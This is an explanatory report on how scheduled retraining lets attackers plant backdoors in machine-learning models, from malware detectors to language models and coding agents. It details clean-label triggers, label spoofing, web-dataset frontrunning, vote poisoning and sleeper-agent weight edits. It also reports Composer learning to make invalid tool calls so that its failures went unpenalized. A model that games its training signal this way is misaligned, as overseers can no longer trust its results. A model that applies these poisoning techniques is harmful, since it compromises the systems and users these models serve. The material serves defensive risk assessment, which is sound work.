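# Backdoor poisoning through the periodic retraining of machine learning models

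## How scheduled retraining can let a backdoor into a model

Operators of many machine learning models retrain them on new data each week or month and release the result as an update. In backdoor poisoning through retraining, an attacker who can write to the new data inserts examples that teach the next version a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. This behaviour appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The updated model works about as well as the old one on all other inputs, so its operators have little reason to look for a backdoor.

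Most of the direct evidence comes from malware detection, which means telling harmful programs from harmless ones. A hypothetical malware detector for Android phones can therefore serve as an example. Its operator trained the first version on 90,000 apps, each labeled "malicious" or "benign", and adds 10,000 newly collected apps to the training set every month. The numbers are round, but researchers have attacked real detectors trained on about this many apps.

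### Why a released detector goes stale

A model learns from old data and works only as long as new inputs resemble that data. Drift is the general term for change over time. In data drift, the inputs change, as when developers adopt a new code library. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage with Semantic Consistency Checks* (2026) follows Gama and colleagues in defining concept drift strictly, as a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. For example, a permission that was once a sign of malware may start to appear in ordinary apps and no longer be strong evidence of it. Many writers use "concept drift" for both kinds of drift.

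Malware drifts partly because its authors try to evade the detector. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) names two motives for rewriting malware: adding functions and avoiding detection. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on Android malware detection, notes that harmless apps also change as their developers add features, and that malware authors imitate the updated apps.

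Malware detectors can lose accuracy if they aren't retrained as apps change. *Moirae* (2026) tested detectors whose training data ended in 2016 on apps from each of the next five years. The accuracy of one fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. The paper proposes a competing system, so it may understate the older detectors' accuracy, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 31-point drop. Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that models retrained on every new batch of 50 samples were much more accurate than models that were never retrained. However, these models classified malware by family rather than detecting it, and each retrained model was tested on apps from the same batch as its training apps, so the test didn't measure how accuracy changes between updates. The gain is probably smaller in practice, but it still gives operators a reason to retrain.

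### One retraining round

A retraining round is one cycle of collecting new data, updating the model and releasing the new version. The new data collected in each round are called the batch.

Retraining starts with collecting samples. Antivirus companies get them from their customers' machines and from open scanning services, where any internet user can submit a file, as Yang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022). In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues call crowdsourced threat feeds "a natural attack injection point".

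Next, every app needs a label, and people can't supply them all. *DRMD* cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day arrive at the Google Play store and that an average company can review 80 a day by hand. At that rate, the operator in the example could review 2,400 apps in a 30-day month, about a quarter of the batch. So the labels come from other software. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues labeled an app benign if no antivirus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and malicious if at least four did.

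The operator next selects the training data, leaving out apps with one, two or three flags under that rule, as well as files its software cannot read. It then trains the model, either from scratch on all 100,000 apps or by fine-tuning, which means updating last month's model on the new data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), treats both methods as open to attack, because the operator controls the training but takes the data from outsiders. Finally, the operator tests the new version on labelled apps kept out of training, compares the score with last month's and, if it holds up, sends the update to the phones.

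### Backdoors and clean labels

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave one of the early demonstrations of backdoor poisoning in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They poisoned a face recognition system so that it identified anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person the attacker had picked. About 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of some 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. The attack success rate is $\Pr(f(x^b) = y^t)$, the probability that the model $f$ gives the attacker's target label $y^t$ to an input $x^b$ containing the trigger, which here is the glasses.

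The other important number is the poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered. For a retrained model, the rate depends on whether "training data" means one month's batch or the whole training set. A hundred poisoned apps in one month are 1% of the detector's batch but 0.1% of its whole training set, so two descriptions of the same attack can give rates that differ by a factor of ten.

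In the simplest attacks, the attacker also writes the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to the class they wanted. Somebody who uploads files to a scanning service cannot change the labels, because the antivirus engines decide them. That leaves clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example carries its correct label. NIST notes that this typically takes more poisoned examples. A likely reason is that a harmless app already looks harmless, so the model relies less on the trigger to classify it correctly. The advantage for the attacker is that a reviewer who checks a poisoned app's label will find it correct.

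### One app, from upload to release

Suppose the attacker writes malware and wants it to get past the detector. The attacker starts with a harmless torch app. The detector works from a long list of yes-or-no features, such as which permissions an app requests and which system functions it calls, and the trigger is a set of these features switched on together. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, an app with feature list $x$ becomes

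$$x^* = (1 - m) \odot x + m$$

where $m$ has a 1 for every feature in the trigger and a 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The trigger features turn to 1 and the rest stay as they were. Their triggers had between 17 and 47 features out of 10,000. An average harmless app already has about 50 switched on, so the additions do not stand out much. To build a trigger into a working app, they transplanted slices of code from other harmless apps.

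The attacker uploads the torch app to a public scanning service, along with 99 others that carry the same trigger. The service's engines detect nothing because the apps are harmless. The operator's software collects the apps and correctly labels them benign, so there is no reason to drop them. The trigger, an unusual combination of features, appears in a hundred training examples, always with the benign label, and the model learns to treat it as strong evidence that an app is harmless. The new version passes its test, and the operator sends it to the phones.

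The attacker then adds the same features to a malicious app without changing what it does. Last month's detector would have caught the app, but the retrained one classifies it as benign because the trigger outweighs the signs of malware.

Yang and colleagues ran a very similar experiment on 149,534 Android apps, using two thirds for training. They poisoned 0.1% of the whole training set, or about 100 apps. They tried to protect ten malware families, one at a time, and the attack success rate ranged from 74% to 98%, with six families above 90%. They counted only malicious apps that an unpoisoned model catches, so ordinary misses do not inflate the figures. They also tuned each trigger to protect only the attacker's own family, reasoning that a malware author has no reason to help competitors and that a narrower backdoor is harder to find. This worked unevenly, as the same triggers succeeded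 between 9% and 66% of the time on other families' malware.

The figures above come from conditions that favour the attacker. The researchers edited feature lists rather than actual apps, and they designed the trigger with the full training set and a copy of the detector's architecture. They also split the apps at random instead of by date, which removes the effect of drift. When they let the attacker see only a tenth of the training data, success rates for the three families they tried were 0.95, 0.75 and 0.49. This restriction is a real handicap, but a malware author would probably still find the attack useful if it got half of their apps through.

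The operator's test would not have revealed the backdoor. Yang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the malware a detector catches with how many of its alarms are right. The clean detector scored 0.926 and the poisoned ones scored between 0.923 and 0.928, with several slightly above the clean one. An accuracy test averages over the inputs it contains, and ordinary malware does not contain the trigger. A few of the poisoned apps could land in the test set by chance, but they are harmless apps labeled as harmless, and the model classifies them that way, so they count as correct answers. To expose the backdoor, a tester needs a malicious app that contains the trigger, and before the attack only the attacker has one.

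### What retraining adds to the danger

An attacker could in principle have planted the same backdoor in the original 90,000 apps, and most research on backdoors assumes a similar approach. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, divide the life of such a system into five stages: problem definition, data management, model construction, system deployment and system maintenance, when the operator monitors and updates the deployed system. Their table includes five backdoor attacks on training data, of which three target data management and one targets model construction. They place only the attack on Android malware detectors by Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Based Android Malware Detectors*, at the maintenance stage, because the model "is retrained periodically". Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards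 a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, had already listed retraining as an optional last phase of the pipeline, with its own poisoning attack.

The separate category is useful because retraining data comes from a live environment where the attacker is already active. A team can build the first training set slowly from archives, but later batches come from wherever the system is in use. NIST describes the same problem in industrial plants, where software that detects attacks on control systems often retrains on operating data to keep up with slow changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to let a real attack pass. Chatbots that learn from their users are also vulnerable. Microsoft's Tay, an example that Cinà and colleagues use, picked up offensive statements from the people it talked to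 without any trigger.

The schedule also gives the attacker more than one try. If each attempt to poison a monthly batch has a 10% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve works is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or about 72%. The 10% is made up, and real attempts would not be independent, but the lack of independence probably favours the attacker, who can learn from each failure.

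Attackers can check whether the backdoor worked because the product has already been released. NIST uses the term "query access" for the ability to submit inputs to a model and see its predictions. To test a malware detector, an attacker may only need to install the software and scan a malicious app that contains the trigger. If the detector passes the app, the backdoor is probably in place. If it flags the app, the attacker has time to change the trigger and upload more apps before the next retraining. Attackers can't run this test before a product's first release.

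It also seems reasonable to suppose that updates are often checked less thoroughly than launches, though the evidence is thin. For example, a model may be reviewed at launch, while its twelfth monthly update is only compared automatically with the eleventh. Chen and Babar call security engineering for these systems "still in its infancy", but this is a judgement on the field rather than a measure of what companies do. They describe two monitoring tools for the maintenance stage, though they don't present either as a way to find backdoors. One estimates how well a model is doing when few labels are available, and the other raises an alarm when the inner layers of a neural network give inconsistent results.

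### Attacks that are easy to confuse with this one

The oldest poisoning attacks made models perform worse overall, which is called availability poisoning. NIST traces them to attacks on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and on spam filters, in 2008. In the spam case, attackers filled junk mail with words from legitimate mail, and after training on it the filter began to block messages that people wanted. The usual accuracy measures tend to reveal such a broad drop in performance, so the operator's monthly test has a decent chance of stopping the attack.

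Targeted poisoning is harder to notice. The attacker picks a few inputs in advance and causes the model to get them wrong without adding a trigger to them.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input at run time until the existing model makes a mistake. Malware authors do this when they rewrite their code until it goes undetected. Retraining is a sensible response to evasion because the next batch can include the rewritten malware, correctly labeled. But regular retraining can also let an attacker introduce a backdoor through poisoned training data.

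According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at run time. A malware author already controls the run-time input, because they write the malware that will carry the trigger. They still have to get poisoned apps into the retraining batch, and this is the step that the operator can do something about.

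## Listing the sources of retraining data and who can alter them

An operator can keep poisoned data out of a batch only after finding every way outsiders' data can get in. Securing a pipeline therefore starts with a list of its data sources. For each source, the operator notes who can write to it, who assigns the labels, whether an outsider can predict the next collection, and roughly what an attacker would pay to get a hundred examples in.

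Labels need their own entry because whoever supplies an example often doesn't label it. Timing matters mainly for sources that moderators clean up. A malicious edit to an encyclopedia may last only a few minutes, so the attacker has to know when someone will copy the page, whereas a file on a scanning service stays there until the operator collects it.

### Scanning services and borrowed labels

The Android detector's labels come from antivirus engines, but people who upload apps can still influence them. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes label spoofing, a way to make the engines attach a wrong label to an app.

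Antivirus engines often recognise malware by a signature, such as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Lan and colleagues repackaged harmless apps with one tiny file of known malware in each, placed in the folder where Android apps keep images and screen layouts. The smallest of the ten malware files they used was 22 bytes long. The apps still do nothing harmful when they run, but the engines recognise the file and flag the whole app. The software that turns apps into lists of features for the study's detectors skips the folder containing the added file, so the file doesn't affect those features. A detector trained on such an app therefore learns to treat an ordinary set of features as a sign of malware.

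The researchers tested this step on the live VirusTotal service by uploading 160 altered apps. Every app triggered at least one alarm, and on average 13 of the 62 engines flagged each one. Under the rule that Yang and colleagues used, four alarms are enough to label an app malicious. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps repackaged without the malware file, and no engine flagged any of them. VirusTotal deleted the 160 altered apps at the researchers' request.

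Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning itself to avoid polluting other people's datasets. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained the detector on 80% of them. In the first attack, which they call denial of service, they tried to make the detector useless by labeling 328 harmless apps, or 1% of the whole training set, as malicious.

The damage depended on the type of model and on how many false alarms the operator tolerated. When the detector was set to flag one harmless app in 1,000, the share of malware caught by a neural network fell from 54.9% to 43.3%. The share caught by gradient-boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees that correct one another, fell from 85.2% to 83.9%, well within the variation between runs. At a looser setting of one false alarm in 100, the neural network's detection rate fell by only two percentage points. The paper's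 abstract describes denial of service with as little as 1% poison, but that description fits only the neural network at the strict setting, where the clean version already missed almost half the malware.

The second attack took much less effort. The researchers tried to get one harmless app, TikTok, blocked. They added five slightly different copies of its feature list to the training data, all labelled "malicious", which made up 0.015% of the training set. At the looser setting, the boosted trees and a simpler linear model then flagged the real TikTok every time, and the neural network did so 80% of the time. The share of malware caught hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack. At the strict setting, five copies had no effect on the trees or the linear model, and it took 50 copies to make the trees flag TikTok half the time. An operator who keeps false alarms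 very rare is therefore better protected, at least with those two models.

Neither attack is a backdoor, since neither has a trigger. Label spoofing also gets apps labeled malicious, whereas a malware author wants the label "benign" and can get it without spoofing. It still belongs in the inventory because it gives the uploader some control over the labels too. The attack costs very little because the repackaging tool is free, and the tool worked without errors on 97.7% of the apps.

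### Web crawls and scheduled snapshots

Developers of language and image models collect much of their training data from the public web. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, so whoever writes a page supplies both the input and the label.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker can make sure a chosen page gets into a dataset of billions of pages. Its prices and percentages date from 2022 and 2023 and are now out of date, but the two mechanisms are still worth checking for.

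In split-view poisoning, a page changes after someone has listed it. The compilers of an image dataset such as LAION-400M publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some domain owners later stop paying for their domains. Anyone can then buy one of these domains and serve different pictures to everyone who later downloads the dataset. The attacker can't alter the captions, which stay in the published list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

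Carlini and colleagues found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it was released. Compiling its list had taken nearly a year, so 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the older lists. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

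A team that retrains from such a list faces this risk in every round. Even if it checked the pictures carefully for the first version, it can get different pictures under the same captions when it downloads them again for the next one.

Carlini and colleagues call the second method frontrunning. It suits sites where moderators soon undo malicious edits, such as Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots, which are copies of the whole site, rather than on the live encyclopedia. In 2022, the English edition made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. An edit made just before the copying stays in the snapshot even if a moderator removes it from the site ten minutes later.

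The attacker therefore has to predict when the copying process will reach a given article. This was easy because the process went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, and Wikimedia published the starting time. If $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot and $t_i$ the moment it reaches article $i$, then

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. If the last snapshot reached an article five hours after it started, the next one will probably do the same. Most of these predictions were right to within about half an hour. Moderators were often slower than that, and about a third of the corrections in an 18-month record came more than an hour after the edit.

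Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. Many smaller editions were more exposed, and across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they note that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would stop anyone from reaching such shares. But a backdoor needs far less than 6.5%, so frontrunning would still be a problem even if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

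In response to split-view poisoning, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish a hash of each picture, and the most popular download tool gained an option to discard any picture that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also throws away good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, only 1.1 million still matched in 2023, mostly because website owners had resized, re-encoded or taken down the rest. Three newer datasets, released after the researchers first published their warning, had no hashes. Wikimedia acknowledged its weakness to frontrunning, and the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for review.

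The poisoned images in this study made a model misjudge particular pictures chosen in advance, which is targeted poisoning without a trigger. Poisoned web text, however, can plant a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained language models from scratch on text that included 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. After this clean training, the largest model still ran the attacker's command on the user's machine about 92% of the time when the trigger was present.

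Frontrunning can also affect operators who don't use Wikipedia data. If the Android detector's software collects apps from an app store at midnight on the first of each month, an attacker who works out the schedule can publish apps the evening before and withdraw them the next morning.

### Votes and clicks from users

Many products collect their users' reactions and train on them. The users write the prompts, the model writes the answers, and a thumbs up or down serves as the label. This looks fairly safe, since a user can't put words into the training data directly and everyone else's votes should outweigh any one person's.

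In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around the first obstacle by having the attacker ask the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, say either that a "wag" is an African jungle animal or that no such species exists. The attacker upvotes the false answer whenever it comes up. The coin flip helps because this kind of training can change the model most when the false answer comes up about half the time. If the model never gave that answer, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, the model would have little left to learn from the votes.

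A test of this attack used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and a batch of 2,000 ratings, 10% of which came from the attacker. Before training, the model picked the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to each prompt. When the attacker could write the training examples directly, the figure was 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

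The attack still worked when other people's votes far outnumbered the poisoned ones. In a version with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without any poison. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary votes don't cancel the poisoned ones because they push in many directions, while the poisoned votes all push in one.

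The results are weaker than these figures suggest. Few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, and when the researchers asked what a wag was without offering choices, the model went back to its original answer. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings in a batch were poisoned, only 16% of the answers to open questions were false. With DPO, a different training method, the rate was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. This effect is much smaller than the main result, though the paper calls the two comparable.

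Insecure code was the exception, and the most worrying result for operators of coding assistants. After the same 10% attack, 60% of the programs the model wrote for open coding tasks disabled the check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues think this is probably because the model had already been trained on plenty of similar code, and strengthening an existing behavior is easier than teaching a new fact.

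None of this is a backdoor, because the attacker leaves no trigger and anyone who asks the right question gets the bad answer. Hillel and colleagues note that attackers in earlier studies did plant triggers through preference ratings, but typically controlled the model's responses as well as the prompts. A backdoor planted by votes alone seems possible and would be much more alarming, but the experiments by Hillel and colleagues don't show one.

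Some products now retrain on user behaviour within hours. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next change. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that the company trains the Tab model on which suggestions users accept, and that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor retrains its larger coding model, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company releases a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for serious loss of quality.

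At that volume a single attacker may seem negligible, but a simple calculation suggests otherwise. In the simplified scheme that the Tab post uses as an illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one costs 0.25. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so training favours any suggestion that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Suppose that honest users accept a certain bad suggestion 10% of the time, and that an attacker's accounts receive a share $s$ of its showings and always accept. Then $p = 0.1(1 - s) + s$, which passes 0.25 once $s$ is above one sixth. In common code no attacker could supply a sixth of the showings. But a trigger is rare by design, and in a file that contains an odd phrase nobody else uses, the attacker would supply nearly all of them.

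This attack is a sketch, and no one has carried it out. Cursor's scheme is more complicated, what the model learns from other code also affects its behavior in the unusual file, and the attacker can only reward suggestions the model already makes. Still, the operator should judge safety by how many honest users ever produce the kind of input an attacker would choose, rather than by the total number of users.

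Composer has already learned bad behavior from its own pipeline, without any attacker. The pipeline used to discard examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as an invalid command to read a file. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had started making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then discarded and never penalized. They fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. The inventory should therefore also list what the operator's software discards, because discard rules shape the model and outsiders may be able to exploit them.

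Fast retraining also makes it harder to hold data back for inspection. The method works best with data from the version being updated, which is why Cursor says it keeps its cycle short. If the company quarantined each batch for a day, Composer's data could be four or five versions old by the time it trained on them.

### Datasets and models from other people

After a language model's initial, general training, developers usually train it further on smaller, more specialised datasets, a step called post-training. They often buy or download these datasets. Many also start from someone else's checkpoint, a saved copy of the numbers a model has learned (its weights). The supplier can alter the data or checkpoint, and so can anyone who has broken into the supplier's systems or contributed to its sources.

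*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November report by Microsoft's security researchers, examines coding agents, which write programs and run commands by themselves. It concludes that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. A backdoor in an agent can therefore be as serious as an ordinary break-in, whereas the same backdoor in a chatbot would only print bad text.

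*Malice in Agentland*, a paper on agents that browse the web and use tools, adds a third route, which it calls environment poisoning. Developers often let a strong model work on live websites, record what it does, and fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites can influence the recordings without editing the dataset. An inventory that lists only "our own agent's logs" as a source would miss this route, because it leaves out the outsiders who control the pages the agent visited.

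An experiment that counts every attempted command as a success when calculating the attack success rate will overstate the danger of a backdoored agent. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which plants a backdoor in small coding models through fine-tuning, points out that a model may respond to the trigger with a malformed command that does nothing.

A checkpoint can also carry a backdoor that didn't come from training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how to make a capable agent sabotage its work by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, so even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal it. But an operator who fine-tunes a downloaded model each month builds every version on that file,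 so the file needs its own row in the inventory. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot the unusual edits, and according to Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, the company hasn't seen anyone use the technique outside research.

### Attacks that have really happened

Researchers have carried out most of the attacks so far. Outsiders have also corrupted live training data several times, and three cases come up often.

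Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users coordinated an attack on it. The users needed only free accounts and saw the results immediately, though their attack was not a backdoor because it used no trigger.

Spammers have tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google reported in 2018 that it had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers supplied both the data and the labels, since they sent the mail and controlled the accounts that rated it. They wanted the filter to let more spam through in general, and Google did not describe a trigger.

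The third case is the closest to the Android detector. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family in 2020. Somebody had used a program to produce many altered copies of a single file and uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. Some of the copies didn't run, but antivirus engines still assigned them to the ransomware family. Any operator who collected samples in that period could have trained a model on broken files labelled as ransomware. This was not a backdoor either, and nobody has established who did it or what they wanted.

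There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor planted through scheduled retraining. Searches for related attacks have also found none. Carlini and colleagues looked for split-view poisoning in two image datasets by checking for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures. The only match belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements.

This is only weak evidence that such backdoors don't exist. Tay failed in public, and the Gmail and VirusTotal attacks showed up as sudden surges in volume. A clean-label backdoor like the one in the torch app would cause neither a public failure nor a surge. A company that found a backdoor in its product would also have little reason to announce it. The cases do show that people already write to these sources on purpose, which is the hardest part of the attack to arrange, but they don't show anyone doing so to plant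 a backdoor.

### A filled-in inventory for the Android detector

The table below applies the four questions to the detector. The detector and the split of its 10,000 monthly apps are invented, and the costs are rough judgements.

| Source | Apps a month | Who can write to it | Who sets the label | Can an outsider predict collection? | Cost of adding 100 apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scanning service | 5,000 | Any internet user | Antivirus engines, which the uploader can mislead | No need, because uploads stay available | Close to nothing |
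| App stores | 3,000 | Any registered developer | Antivirus engines | Yes, if the crawl runs on a fixed day | Low: developer accounts and some waiting |
| Customers' phones | 1,500 | Any customer, including an attacker who installs the product | Antivirus engines | No need, because phones send in new apps as they meet them | Low: a few phones or simulated phones |
| Paid malware feed | 500 | The supplier and everyone the supplier collects from | The supplier | Yes, if deliveries follow a schedule | Unknown until the supplier names its sources |
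| Customers' reports of false alarms | None, but they change labels | Any customer | The customer, unless an analyst checks the report | No need, because the form is always open | Low: a hundred reports |
| Downloaded starting model | None, but every version builds on it | The publisher and anyone with access to its account | Does not apply | Yes, since the operator downloads it once or at known releases | High for most attackers, though one success is enough |

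App stores are a somewhat safer source than the one in the first row, because their review of submissions slows the attack and ties it to a developer account. But the review looks for harmful apps, not for attempts to poison the training data, so the harmless torch app would pass it.

The rows can also overlap, since the supplier of the paid feed may well collect from the same scanning service. If so, an app that arrives by both routes has only one origin, and the second copy doesn't confirm the first. The operator can only find out by asking the supplier, and should give a supplier who won't answer the same level of trust as the scanning service.

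The label column has the same problem on a larger scale. Antivirus engines label 9,500 of the 10,000 apps, so an attacker who can make the engines mislabel apps can affect three sources at once. Analysts can't make up for this, because they can check only 2,400 apps a month by hand, fewer than half of those from the scanning service alone.

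## Estimating how much poison is needed and how long the attack window lasts

An attacker with access to the training data still needs enough poisoned examples to plant a backdoor and enough time to insert them. The operator can roughly estimate both. The attack window is the period when data an attacker can write may still enter a model in use, and its length depends mostly on the operator's schedule.

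### When the window opens and closes

Suppose the operator had trained the Android detector once, on the original 90,000 apps, and never updated it. The attack window would have opened when collection began and closed at the data cut-off, after which no new app could enter the training set. If the attacker had uploaded the torch app even a day later, they could have affected the model only by breaking into the operator's systems and changing the stored data.

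Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) made the same distinction in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, arguing that attackers usually can't access an existing training database but can supply new data, because collectors gather malware from websites and from honeypots, which are decoy computers that invite attacks. Scheduled retraining keeps renewing that opportunity. In the example, a new window opens as soon as the last one closes, until the operator stops updating the product.

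How long a single poisoned app affects retraining depends on which old data the operator keeps. If the operator trains on everything collected so far, the app stays in every later training set until someone removes it. If the operator keeps only the last three batches, the app drops out after three rounds. If the operator fine-tunes only on the newest batch, the model trains on the app in one round, and later clean updates may remove the backdoor.

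A month's delay between collecting a batch and training on it means the attacker has to upload a month earlier, but it doesn't shorten the window.

### What twelve attempts add up to

If the operator's checks let through only 5% of poisoned batches, the attacker has a $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%, chance of getting at least one batch through in twelve independent monthly rounds, by the same calculation that turned a 10% chance per round into 72% a year. Over five years, the chance rises to 95%. To hold the yearly risk at 5%, the operator would need checks that let through only 0.43% of poisoned batches, or about one in 230.

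Real retraining rounds are not independent, which can raise or lower the yearly figure. If the attacker learns from each failure, so that the chance of getting through starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a month, the yearly figure rises to 74%. In a growing training set, an attempt that got through but was too small to work still helps later ones, because its apps are still there when the next batch arrives.

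However, the same checks may well give the same result every month. In the extreme case, they either stop this kind of attack every time or miss it every time, and the 5% reflects only uncertainty about which. Twelve attempts are then no more likely to succeed than one, so the chance of success over the year stays at 5% as long as the attacker doesn't change methods.

Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If each rejected batch gives the operator a one-in-five chance of tracing the uploads and permanently shutting the attacker out, the attacker's chance of succeeding within a year falls from 46% to 20%. All these inputs are invented, but they suggest that the attacker's chances depend heavily on what the operator does after a rejection. If the software drops suspicious apps without alerting the operator, the attacker can try again next month.

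Passing the checks is also only half the job. The batch has to contain enough poison to work.

### How much poison has worked on malware detectors

Li and colleagues appear to have published the first direct study of Android malware detectors under scheduled retraining, in 2021 and 2022. They assumed that the operator retrains periodically, for example every month, on data collected in the wild, and that the attacker has no access to the training set. They tested a backdoor attack on four well-known detectors. With a four-feature trigger and a poison rate of 0.3%, up to 99% of 750 malware samples evaded detection.

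The 99% is the best result, not a typical one, and it is unclear whether the attack needs false labels. Li and colleagues reject the assumption that an attacker controls the labelling, but *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack as relying on reversed labels. If that is right, the attacker needs malware that is falsely labelled "benign" in the training data, and would first have to get it past the antivirus engines. That is harder than uploading a harmless torch app, although antivirus engines do miss new malware.

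The Jigsaw Puzzle attack by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because its poison is clean-label. It also worked with only about 100 poisoned apps, or 0.1% of the whole training set. That seems to be enough partly because a trigger meant for a single malware family has to change less of what the model has learned.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran the older attack by Severi, Meyer and colleagues, designed to protect all malware, on the same dataset. With 0.1% poison it succeeded 34% of the time. Increasing the poison to 4% of the whole training set raised the success rate to 53%, and a larger trigger of 80 features raised it to 89%. The older attack therefore needed about 4,000 apps to roughly match the newer one's results with 100.

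The amount of poison needed also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. Yang and colleagues designed their triggers on a neural network and then used them against a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. At 0.1% poison, the success rates for three malware families were 92%, 20% and 13%. At 0.5%, or about 500 apps, they rose to 100%, 76% and 80%. An attacker who doesn't know which model the operator uses can make up for much of that disadvantage by uploading more poisoned apps.

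Attackers can get by with far fewer poisoned apps if they choose them carefully. Tian and colleagues picked harmless programs that are unusual for their class and built triggers from feature values that are rare in the training data. They report that one poisoned sample was enough for EMBER, a large dataset of Windows programs, and ten for DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps. Their strongest attacker knows the whole training set and can edit feature lists directly, so most real attackers would probably need more. They also found that adding many badly chosen samples can weaken an attack, so the number of poisoned apps alone is a poor measure of the danger.

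*RPP* (2026), which proposes a way to detect poisoned samples, reports preliminary experiments on extremely uneven datasets, in which one class is much larger than another. A poison rate of 0.3% gave an attack success rate above 95%. Malware datasets are often uneven, and the one that Yang and colleagues used had about nine harmless apps for each malicious one. *RPP* also suggests that no defence is necessary when an attack succeeds less than half the time. That seems wrong for malware, because an attacker still benefits from getting 40% of malicious apps past a detector.

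### A 0.3% target in the running example

The 0.3% poisoning rate in the study by Li and colleagues is a reasonable planning figure, though clearly not a minimum. The number of apps this represents depends on the operator's training set.

| How the operator retrains | Apps in the training data | Poisoned apps needed | Share of each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the newest batch alone | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |
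| From scratch on the last three batches | 30,000 | 90 | 0.9% if all in one month, 0.3% if spread over three |
| From scratch on everything, attack in the first round | 100,000 | 300 | 3% |
| From scratch on everything, attack over ten rounds | 190,000 | 570, or 57 a month | 0.57% |

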